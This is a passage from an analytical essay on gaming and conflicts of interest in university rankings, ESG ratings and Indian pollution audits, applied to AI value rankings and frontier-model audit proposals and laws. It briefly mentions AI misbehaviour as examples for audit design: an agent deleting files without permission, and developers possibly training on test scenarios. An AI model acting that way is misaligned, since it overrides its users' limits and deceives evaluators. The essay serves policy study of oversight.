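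The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied such behaviour in law schools, most famously in their 2007 article *Rankings and Reactivity*. They and their team conducted about 170 interviews with people in legal education, according to the Obermann Center (2013) at the University of Iowa, and found schools changing their services, scholarships and even missions. Three changes illustrate how closely the schools had studied the formula:

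- Admissions offices set target numbers for test scores and grades, and some devised formulas for hitting them.
- Schools took in more transfer students in the second year, because only first-year students' scores counted.
- Schools promoted their professors' achievements to improve their results in the reputation surveys.

Admitting weaker applicants as transfers is the clearest case of gaming. A school that wants 200 graduates a year can admit 170 first-year students and add 30 transfers a year later. It teaches almost the same students and collects most of the same tuition, but the 30 lowest test scores no longer count in its ranking.

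Law school ranks also influenced which applicants enrolled. A school that dropped a few places by chance could attract weaker applicants the next year, and its rank could then fall because of them. AI developers could enter a similar cycle if buyers' contracts funded improvements to the next model.

### Paid advice from the ranker

QS, a British company, publishes a world university ranking and sells advice, advertising and data to universities. Rankers rarely disclose which universities are customers, so outsiders usually can't test whether customers do better. Igor Chirikov, a researcher at Berkeley, was able to identify customers in Russia, where public universities must publish their large contracts. He found that 22 of the 28 Russian universities in the main QS ranking had bought QS-related services, for about $2.9 million in total over eight years, Inside Higher Ed reported in 2021.

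Chirikov called a university a frequent client if it had at least five contracts, which was true of roughly a quarter of them. Between 2016 and 2021 the frequent clients rose by 191 places on average and the others by 74. The frequent clients might simply have improved more, so he compared each group's progress with its progress in the Times Higher Education ranking, which uses similar measures. This method is called difference-in-differences:

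effect of contracts = (clients' gain at QS − others' gain at QS) − (clients' gain at Times − others' gain at Times).

The estimated effect was 0.75 standard deviations, or about 140 places. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.42, or roughly 15 to 265 places, so the effect could be trivial or very large.

Chirikov also looked at the number of teachers per student, which makes up a fifth of the QS score and which universities report themselves. Frequent clients gained about 14 points on this measure at QS, but the ratios they gave Times Higher Education and the Russian government showed no matching improvement. This estimate is less certain than the estimate for ranks because its confidence interval includes zero. Still, 12 Russian universities were in the world's top 100 for this ratio, while only one was in the top 100 overall, which is a good reason to doubt the data.

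The study can't show why clients rose. QS staff may have accepted generous figures from good customers, perhaps without realising it, or the universities may have learned from QS's advice how to report their data as favourably as possible. Chirikov argues that an ambitious university would have reported inflated figures to every ranker, so ambition alone doesn't explain the results. But some universities may have cared most about the QS ranking, so they bought more from QS and worked harder on its measures. In each case, a university that didn't buy advice would lose ranking places to those that did, even if it taught just as well.

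QS replied that its consulting contracts state that the work has no direct relation to a university's place in any ranking, and that staff who compile the rankings must follow a conflict-of-interest policy. This reply doesn't explain Chirikov's numbers. QS could have answered him more convincingly by publishing its client list and the data it had accepted from those clients.

A second study found a correlation between buying a ranker's services and later rising in its ranking, according to The PIE News' *“Reconsider use of global rankings with conflicts of interest”, sector told* (2021). Nobody can yet repeat Chirikov's test on Arena because Arena doesn't publish a full list of its customers. A government that buys AI could make such a test possible by requiring bidders to disclose what they have paid any ranker they cite.

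### What applicants gain

An applicant can't visit hundreds of universities, and universities fill their brochures with flattering figures. A league table puts graduation rates, class sizes and spending side by side under common definitions. The 2026 U.S. News edition used up to 17 measures for national universities, and U.S. News also publishes separate lists for good value and social mobility, which help readers with different priorities. Rankings also give universities a reason to fix real problems, as Clemson did with its graduation rate.

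Most of these benefits come from the underlying data, so applicants could have them without an overall rank. But applicants also react to the rank itself, and even to its place on the page. Bowman and Bastedo (2009), in *Getting on the Front Page*, studied admissions from 1998 to 2005 and found that universities received a substantial admissions boost the year after they moved onto the front page of the ranking. One former Temple student testified that he chose Fox over another school only because it was ranked number one.

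### Withdrawals and new weights

In November 2022 Yale Law School said it would stop giving data to U.S. News, and Harvard and many other law schools followed. Harvard Medical School withdrew in January 2023. In response, U.S. News cut the combined weight of the reputation surveys in its law ranking from 40 to 25 per cent. But it kept ranking the law schools that had left, using public data, and Yale still shared first place in the next edition. The developer of a publicly available AI model would have the same difficulty leaving a ranking, because anyone with access to the model can test it.

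Columbia left the undergraduate ranking in 2023. That year U.S. News also reduced the weight of test scores, high school class standing and alumni donations in its undergraduate formula, according to UCLA Alumni's *UCLA’s no. 2 public school ranking*. Mainstay, which sells software to colleges, reported that some public universities rose sharply as a result and some prestigious private ones fell. Their teaching had not suddenly changed, but a contract that depended on a place in the top 20 would have had different winners because the publisher changed its formula.

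In mid-2025 Columbia agreed to pay $9 million to settle its former students' lawsuit, without admitting wrongdoing. TaxProf Blog's *Columbia Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over Its Submission of Incorrect Data* (2025) notes that the settlement covers some 22,000 people, who would receive about $273 each if all of them applied. That is small compared with the cost of a Columbia degree. The settlement came three years after a professor, working unpaid, had found the errors.

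The reputation survey has changed least. NORC (2025), a research organisation based at the University of Chicago, reviewed international rankings in September 2025 and warned that such surveys reinforce themselves and are vulnerable to respondents with an incentive to distort them. The U.S. News edition published that month still based 20 per cent of the score on university leaders' opinions of one another's institutions.

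## ESG ratings: scores for values without an agreed measure

Agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters have less common ground to work from than university rankers, since most people agree that a high graduation rate is better than a low one. An ESG rating is a score for how a company handles matters such as carbon emissions, the treatment of workers and the independence of its board. The first appeared in the 1980s for a small group of investors that included religious organisations. Banks, insurers and investment funds now use the ratings to choose investments, and some companies use them to choose suppliers. Investors pay for most ratings, so the issuer-pays conflict is weaker than in credit rating, although some companies pay to be rated.

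No event like a bond default shows when an ESG rating is wrong, and rankings of AI models by their values have the same problem. Stock returns are a poor substitute. Alves, Krueger and van Dijk (2025) compared seven agencies' ratings with the returns on more than 16,000 stocks in 48 countries and found very little connection. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) think the ratings do contain information about returns, but that noise obscures it. Even a strong link would not show that the ratings are right, because a company can treat its workers badly and still make money for its shareholders.

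### How far six raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six well-known raters' 2014 scores for the same 924 companies. The correlation between two raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. For credit ratings, a similar calculation gives 0.99.

If scores follow a bell curve, two raters whose scores have a correlation of 0.54 agree on which of two random companies is better about 68 per cent of the time. They would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, and about 95 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.99. At 0.54, only about a third of the companies in one rater's top tenth would also be in the other's, so a fund that bought the top tenth would hold mostly different companies depending on which rater it used.

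The raters disagreed most about governance, where the average correlation between their scores was 0.30. This is surprising, because public records can settle some governance questions, such as whether one person is both chief executive and chair of the board. Yet the scores of the two raters that covered that question had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, one pair of raters had a negative correlation, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

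### Scope, measurement and weight

To find out why the raters disagreed, Berg and colleagues sorted the 709 indicators the raters used into 64 categories, such as water and corruption, and estimated how much each category counted in each overall rating. They then divided the disagreement into three parts.

Scope differs when one rater counts something that another leaves out, such as a company's lobbying. Two organisations that rank AI models for honesty would differ in scope if only one of their constitutions had a criterion about flattery.

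Measurement differs when raters use different evidence for the same thing. To assess labour practices, one rater might count the workers who leave and another the workers who sue. Similarly, if two AI constitutions both require a model to admit its mistakes, one organiser might test this by having a user point out an error, and the other by checking whether an agent reports its own failed work unprompted. Measurement can differ even when the wording and the test are identical, as in EigenBench, whose judges interpret the same constitution in different ways.

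Raters who cover the same things may still weight them differently. If an AI model's constitution lists honesty and kindness without ranking them, each judge has to decide which takes priority.

Here is an invented case in which two organisations score the same AI model, with 0 for an average model.

| Criterion | First rater's score | First rater's weight | Second rater's score | Second rater's weight |
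|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits mistakes | +2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Is polite | +1 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.2 |
| Protects privacy | Not covered | None | −2 | 0.4 |
| Overall | +1.5 | | −1.0 | |

The overall scores are 2.5 points apart, and the gap breaks down as

gap = scope + measurement + weight.

Scope accounts for 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points, because only the second rater covers privacy. For measurement, both raters need the same weights, and the simplest choice is the average of the two. Admitting mistakes then has a weight of 0.45, so the three-point difference in scores contributes 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 points. The remaining 0.35 comes from the weights. An auditor with only the overall scores would see one good rating and one bad one, but with the breakdown would know to start with the two tests for admitting mistakes.

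Berg and colleagues did this for every pair of raters, using common weights they estimated statistically. On average, measurement accounted for 56 per cent of the disagreement, scope for 38 per cent and weight for only 6 per cent. Raters who adopted the same weights would therefore still disagree almost as much.

The exact split between scope, measurement and weight depends partly on the researchers' choices. If they had matched only identical indicators, all of the disagreement would have counted as scope. A different set of categories gave a similar result, but a second statistical method made scope as important as measurement. Weight mattered little either way.

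Measurement accounted for only 17 per cent of the disagreement between two of the raters, KLD and MSCI. The same company owned both, and they probably used much of the same data.

### One impression behind many scores

A rater that scored a company well in one category also tended to score it well in others, even after accounting for the company's general quality. This "rater effect" accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in category scores. One possible cause is that the same analyst covers a whole company and carries a good impression from one category to the next. Another is that some raters give a low mark for every unanswered question, so a company that skips many questions scores badly in every category.

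An AI judge that applies eight criteria to one answer could make a similar mistake if a warm tone raised the answer's honesty score. The eight scores would then look like more evidence than they are. At S&P Global, one of the six raters, a tenth of the categories explained 75 per cent of the overall rating. An organiser could assign each criterion to a different judge. This would stop one judge's impression on one criterion from affecting its scores on the others, but it would not remove a bias towards warm tones that all the judges shared.

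### Scores that changed afterwards

An outsider checking a rater's past work needs the scores that customers saw at the time. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself*, found that these can be hard to get. They downloaded ESG scores for 2011 to 2017 from Refinitiv, a large supplier of financial data, in September 2018 and again in September 2020. In the second download, the typical overall score was 18 per cent lower and the typical environmental score was 44 per cent lower. Only 70 per cent of the entries in the top tenth were the same in both downloads.

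Refinitiv had announced a new method in April 2020 and applied it to old scores as well as new ones. Companies that didn't report on a yes-or-no item now received no marks for it instead of half marks. The new method may well be better, but the researchers also compared two downloads from early 2021, six weeks apart and with no new method in between, and found that 86 per cent of the past scores had changed again. Refinitiv had not announced these changes, most of which were small.

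The underlying data had changed for only 6 per cent of the scores. The researchers attribute most of the score changes to how Refinitiv combined the data. Part of the explanation may be that the scores rank companies against their peers, so a correction to one company's data can change other companies' scores. EigenBench's scores have the same property.

The 2020 revision also made the scores appear to predict shareholder returns. In the revised data, companies with environmental and social scores one standard deviation higher later earned their shareholders 0.94 percentage points more a year. The original data showed no such link. An investor who tested a strategy on the revised scores would have seen a profit that nobody could have earned with the scores available at the time.

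Berg, Fabisik and Sautner suspect that Refinitiv had an incentive to create this link, because investors prefer ratings that predict returns. They don't prove intent. The link could also have arisen unintentionally, because the new method penalised companies for not reporting, and companies whose shares were doing well may have reported more.

The organiser of a value ranking could create the same illusion by accident. If the third-ranked model caused a serious incident, the organiser might add a criterion covering such incidents and recalculate the previous year's scores, moving the model down to ninth. Anyone who later looked up that year's ranking would think the organiser had identified the risk before the incident.

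An organiser can prevent this by keeping a dated copy of every ranking, along with the answers and verdicts it is based on, and by publishing any revision next to the original. These records matter more for AI models than for companies, because nobody can retest a model once its developer withdraws it. A government may also have to show, years later, what rank a model held on the day it won a contract. Refinitiv began selling dated scores in January 2021 as an additional subscription. A public ranking should provide dated scores free, since the people who find errors in rankings are often unpaid.

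### The European Union's rules for raters

*Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* has applied to ESG raters since 2 July 2026. It requires raters that operate in the EU to get authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which can inspect and fine them. ESMA already supervises credit rating agencies.

A company that issues ESG ratings may not also sell consulting services or credit ratings, or carry out audits, from the same legal entity. A sister company still can, so the group may earn money from the companies it rates. A similar rule for AI would probably let Arena's owners split the leaderboard and the paid tests into two companies and profit from both.

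Raters also have to publish their methods and main assumptions. EU legislators preferred separate environmental, social and governance ratings, and a rater that combines the three has to disclose the weight of each. It should also disclose whether a rating is absolute or relative. Buyers of AI models would need to know the same about a value ranking.

Rated companies may ask for the data behind their rating and point out factual errors, but they may not influence the method or the result. That limit seems wise. Cornaggia found in *ESG Ratings Management* that companies can influence their ratings when they deal with raters during the rating process, and that the resulting improvements appear cosmetic.

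The regulation does not require raters to agree. Its preamble rules out interference with their methods and treats variety as useful, because investors want different things from a rating.

The rules exempt academics who publish ratings for non-commercial purposes and non-profits that publish them free of charge. The same exemptions in an AI law would probably cover EigenBench and the AI Safety Index. The rules also exempt ratings that only the customer sees, which leaves room for rating shopping.

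The EU's law on ESG ratings had already begun to apply when the detailed rules on disclosure and separation came out in late July, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026). The rules on what an application must contain followed on 1 September, according to MLex's *EU ESG rating providers' authorization, recognition rules published* (2026).

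Existing large raters had until 2 November to apply and may continue to operate while ESMA decides. Small ones can register under lighter rules for three years, according to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*. ESMA's *List of registered ESG providers* (2026), dated 13 August, contains 13 raters. All are under the lighter rules, and none is among the six in *Aggregate Confusion*. One of those six, Morningstar Sustainalytics (2026), told ESMA in July that it would apply. The August list therefore doesn't show how the law will work for the largest raters. British rules will not take effect until June 2028, according to Wraight's *FCA finalises rules to make ESG rating providers seek authorisation* (2026).

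### Should value ratings agree?

When ESG raters disagree about a company, the company gets mixed signals about what to improve and may decide that improving isn't worth the money. A chief executive whose bonus depends on one rating can raise that rating while neglecting everything it doesn't measure.

People have different ideas of what a good company is, and a merged score can hide those differences. The same is true of AI models. Suppose two groups of users score three models out of 10. The first group wants a warm adviser and gives X a 9, Y a 1 and Z a 6. The second wants a blunt one and gives X a 1, Y a 9 and Z a 6. Z comes first with an average of 6, and X and Y tie on 5, although neither group would choose Z. A patient helpline would be better off with X, and an office that reviews engineering plans would be better off with Y.

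Berg and colleagues argued in 2023 that standardising ESG ratings would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate. Agreement among raters also does not show that they are right, since the credit rating agencies shared a mistaken view of house prices before 2008.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon consider it legitimate for raters to differ in scope and weight, because their customers also have different priorities. They see differences in measurement as a problem, because they think ratings should ultimately rest on checkable facts. This distinction is useful, but values also affect how raters measure. Whether to judge labour practices by resignations or by lawsuits depends partly on what one thinks workers are owed, so some of the 56 per cent must reflect values as well as error. Values presumably account for a larger share of the measurement differences when raters score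 kindness.

The organiser of a value ranking could apply the distinction to each criterion separately. If a computer log can show whether an agent deleted a file without permission, two rankings should agree about it, and if they don't, someone should recheck the logs. For kindness, the organiser could publish separate results for groups of judges who read the constitution differently. Buyers could then choose their own criteria and weights and apply them to detailed scores from several raters, as Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon suggest for investors. But a buyer who had already seen the scores could choose weights that make a preferred model win, so a public body would have to publish its weights before seeing the scores.

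## Who chooses and pays the auditor: an experiment in India and the proposals for AI

The SEC never set up the board that would have chosen which agency rated each mortgage security, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. But economists have tested a similar idea on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial that the economists ran with the state's pollution regulator. Auditors filed far fewer false reports when the plants no longer chose or paid them, and the plants then polluted less.

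### The old system

From 1996, a court order required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the regulator. A firm could lose its certificate for a false report, and it couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

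Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors had probably skipped some of the measurements and invented the results.

To check the measurements, the researchers had engineering colleges repeat them at some of the plants. One pollutant measured was particulate matter (fine dust and soot) from boilers, which is legally limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

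| Particulate readings under the old system | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 93% | 41% |
| Between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | 73% | 19% |

Auditors evidently favoured figures just below the limit, which would pass without attracting attention. They reported such figures even for some plants that polluted much less, presumably because inventing a number was cheaper than measuring. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

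### Four changes at once

The trial included all 473 plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat, that the researchers found eligible for these audits. They randomly placed 233 in a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A common pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
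- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without notice, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. These repeat visits were called back-checks. The colleges weren't allowed to audit plants of this type themselves, so they weren't competing for the work.
- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Even with a 20 per cent chance of a back-check on each visit, a firm that repeatedly falsified its readings would probably have at least one of those visits checked. If it falsified readings on ten visits and the chances were independent, the colleges would check at least one of them about 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

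To set the accuracy pay, the researchers calculated an error for each pollutant:

error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings.

The researchers averaged each auditor's errors for water and for air, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. As written, the formula lets errors in opposite directions cancel out, so averaging the sizes of the errors would probably be better for anyone copying it.

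### More honest reports and less pollution

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, from 29 to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some auditors still altered their figures. For particulates, 39 per cent of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared reports by the same firm, readings from plants in the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The same firms reported more honestly under the new system's terms of work, so the difference can't be due to better firms joining that system. This suggests that screening AI auditors for expertise or good character would not be enough.

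About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.41. J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also raise the estimate. Capping the highest readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

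The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is because the regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits changed what plants did only where a serious penalty was likely. An accurate audit of an AI developer would probably change little unless a regulator or a buyer acted on it.

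### Which change mattered most

The trial can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. The sample was too small to test them separately.

Reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old one, when the accuracy pay began. This suggests that the pay made auditors more honest, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so something else that changed between the two years could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that audit firms reported more accurately at plants in the old system after a back-check there.

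Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could pocket a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it. Back-checks alone would be weak because plants would still prefer to rehire a lenient auditor. And a plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen.

They estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

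### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the court that had created the audits didn't give permission until 2015. The new guidelines required random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Software has made the assignments since March 2015, so neither the plants nor officials can choose the auditor.

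The regulator did not adopt the on-site back-checks. 3ie, which supported the trial, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials were still only reading the auditors' reports. A former official said the regulator had taken up the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suspects that the obstacle was money, staffing or the influence of existing auditors. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but continued to let plants certify themselves.

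The trial tested assignment and fixed fees only in combination with back-checks, so it doesn't show how well Gujarat's present system works without them. Governments that copy the idea for AI may also be tempted to drop back-checks, because the checks cost money every year and annoy the auditors.

### Who would choose the auditor of an AI developer

Three of the main proposals for auditing frontier AI (the most advanced models) differ in who selects the auditor, who pays and who checks the auditor's work.

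| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, mostly on paper |
| Gujarat's trial | Researchers, at random | A common pool | Engineering colleges, through back-checks |
| Licensed verification organisations | The developer | The developer | A government licensing body |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through a fee | The clearinghouse, with government oversight |
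| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, which the developer selects | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, which pays for mistakes |

A fourth proposal, for graded levels of assurance, concerns how deeply an auditor looks. Organisers could combine it with any of the arrangements in the table.

Under one proposal, a government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private verification organisations to certify developers against them. The scholar Gillian Hadfield calls such arrangements "regulatory markets". The non-profit Fathom has drafted model legislation, and its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* promotes the plan as a third way between government and industry control. Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than officials and can update their standards faster than legislators can change a law.

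Weil (2026) objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers would select and pay the organisations that certify them, as banks did with credit rating agencies. A developer could then shop around for the most lenient one.

Supporters reply that the government could revoke the licence of a lenient organisation. Weil, a law professor, doubts this would work, because governments lack the expertise to detect leniency. Gujarat's old system supports his view, since auditors there also risked losing their certificates and still filed many false reports. But the trial suggests a remedy that needs less expertise inside government. A regulator could pay licensed organisations to repeat random samples of one another's tests, just as the regulator in Gujarat could rely on engineering colleges.

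Legislators are already acting on the idea. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has created a pilot program with up to five such verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it from lawsuits. A California bill, SB 813, would have gone further by shielding certified developers from liability, but it failed. Weil warns that a company with such protection has a reason to do only what the certificate requires.

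The proposal closest to the Gujarat trial is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. It proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, fund them through an opt-in industry fee and assign them to audits. An auditor's next job would then not depend on pleasing the last developer. The steady funding should also help new auditors enter the field.

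The opt-in fee is the weakest part, because a voluntary scheme for AI would probably miss some of the developers that most need an audit. Even in Gujarat, where the law required audits, about 30 per cent of the plants in the trial filed none in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were avoiding audits.

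Assignment also works better when there are many auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the trial, and more wanted to take part than the researchers needed. If only three organisations could assess a frontier model, a developer would soon know all of them, and the clearinghouse would find it hard to exclude one for poor work. Garcia and Siegel Singh say that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and a federal clearinghouse might face political pressure over which auditors to accredit.

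A smaller step would be to pool only the money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund for assessors who meet set standards, but warns funding alone is not enough.

Weil would require developers to insure themselves against the harm their models cause to others. An insurer that judged a developer too leniently would charge too little and lose money on claims, so it would have a reason to assess the risk accurately. It could hire the same specialists that a verification organisation would. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned.

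This incentive weakens when the possible harm is larger than the insurer's capital, because the insurer can't pay more than it has:

insurer's expected loss = chance of the harm × the smaller of the harm and the insurer's capital.

Suppose an insurer has $10 billion and can lose no more than that. A 1 per cent chance of $100 million in damage gives it an expected loss of $1 million, equal to the expected harm. A one-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage gives it an expected loss of only $10 million, although the expected harm is $1 billion. The premium would then reflect only a hundredth of the expected harm.

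Weil acknowledges this limit and wants public oversight of extreme risks. He would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment during tests, also make catastrophes less likely. That seems plausible for security failures. Insurance would help little with values such as kindness, because a model that is cold or flatters its users will seldom cause a loss that anyone can claim for.

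A proposal from January 2026 sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. The levels would let readers see how much scrutiny "independently audited" refers to, since the phrase currently covers everything from a few days of testing to a deep investigation.

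A level describes the audit, however, not the result, so a hurried buyer might take a high number as a recommendation even if the model did badly. A thorough audit can also be dishonest if the developer chose the auditor and nobody repeats any of the work. Auditors at the higher levels would need extensive access to confidential material, which developers may be unwilling to give to someone they haven't chosen.

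### What the law requires now

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The requirement takes effect in January 2028 and applies to developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must have a yearly audit and publish a redacted report (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

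Under the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. However, the bill's audit section does not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the next year. If an audit costs $2 million, an auditor who hopes to keep the client for five more years has $10 million at stake, even though no single payment depends on the findings. The section also has no equivalent of Gujarat's three-year limit and does not provide for back-checks.

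*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that an auditor in Illinois will mainly check whether the company follows the Act and its own published safety framework. A company with modest promises could therefore pass easily. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The higher figure is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading companies.

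California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The New York bill originally did, but legislators removed the requirement during negotiations that, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, industry heavily influenced. Developers must still publish and follow a plan that covers, among other things, the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks (New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). New York is also creating an enforcement office funded by fees on developers, which gives it a way to collect money for oversight without letting a developer choose who does the work.

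Developers may sign the European Union's code of practice as one way to comply with its AI Act. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they can also show compliance by other means. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2026. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm, unless a model is as safe as another that has already been shown to be safe or they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

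The second exception could matter a great deal while qualified evaluators are scarce, and it gives developers little reason to help the profession grow. The AI Act itself does not explicitly require audits of how companies carry out their own evaluations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

### Evaluators' ties to the laboratories

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading laboratories. Critics have singled out people at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR investigated a July 2026 security breach involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR has also hired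 someone from Anthropic.

METR has said it takes no funding from frontier laboratories, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials also say that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a laboratory are well placed to test its models.

An evaluator that refuses laboratories' money avoids the incentive that did the most obvious damage in credit rating. It still depends on laboratories for early access to their next models, which they can decline to give. A legal right of access would help. Personal ties are harder to avoid, and disclosing them is probably the realistic answer. In Illinois, an audit report must list the people involved and their conflicts of interest.

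The critics also object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement long concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Fear of catastrophe might make an evaluator too harsh, while having friends at a laboratory might make the same evaluator too lenient. A back-check by people with different ties could expose either bias, but arguing about an evaluator's friends cannot establish whether a test result was right.

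Newer organisations face similar questions. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the non-profit AVERI to promote independent audits. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Brundage says these donors want more accountability, which may well be true. A donation from an employee is also different from a fee paid by a company, but readers of AVERI's work should still know about these donations.

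### Review by rival laboratories

In September 2026 Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, suggested that laboratories in the United States and China could review each other's models. Curi reports that some people thought this unlikely because the companies compete fiercely.

Rival laboratories have the expertise to audit each other, which governments and small non-profits struggle to afford, and they have no wish to flatter a competitor. But they have a reason to exaggerate its faults, as some university leaders may have done when they scored one another's institutions. Or they might agree, openly or not, to be lenient with each other. A deep review would also require a company to show its most valuable secrets to the people best able to copy them.

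Rivals could still help find failures that a neutral tester can reproduce, such as a model deleting files without permission. They would be less useful for judging kindness, especially if they used their own models as judges, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

### Where a value ranking would fit

A value ranking is most useful early in an audit, when the auditor is deciding what to examine. If a model fell from second to ninth for honesty after an update, the auditor could start by reading its records of unfinished tasks. Ranking public models also has an advantage over deeper audits, because the organiser doesn't need the developer's permission and so can't lose access by publishing a bad result.

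However, the organiser sees only the answers. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises the EU code's examples of what an independent evaluator may need, which include the model's written reasoning, measurements of its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. A method like EigenBench uses none of these. It also can't cover models that a company uses only internally, or reveal whether the developer trained a model on the test scenarios.

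Back-checks would be cheaper for AI than for factories, since a second team can send a model the same requests without visiting anyone. Suppose an auditor reports that a model failed 2 per cent of a large set of safety tests, and the second team repeats 200 of them chosen at random. If the true failure rate is 6 per cent, the team should find about 12 failures rather than four, and has less than a 1 per cent chance of finding four or fewer. The team would have to test the same version with the same system prompt, and hide who was asking so that the developer couldn't treat its requests differently.

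For kindness, a back-check of this kind could show that the organiser had reported the judges' verdicts honestly, but not that the verdicts were right. The colleges in Gujarat measured something physical, with instruments unaffected by the auditors' interests. A second panel of AI judges might make the same errors as the first, so at least some of the back-checks would need human judges.

An auditor with access to a developer's records could also check things that the ranking's organiser can't, such as how many versions of a model the developer tested before choosing one. But the audits in Illinois concern catastrophic risk, and an auditor there is entitled only to the material needed for that purpose. A buyer who wanted someone to check the records behind a kindness score would have to write that access into the contract.

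## Buying AI for government: what happens when a rank decides a contract

US federal agencies already have to consider a language model's values before they buy it, and a vendor that breaks the rules can lose its contract. But the rules don't set a standard way to measure those values, so a ready-made ranking is tempting.

### Two principles for purchased models

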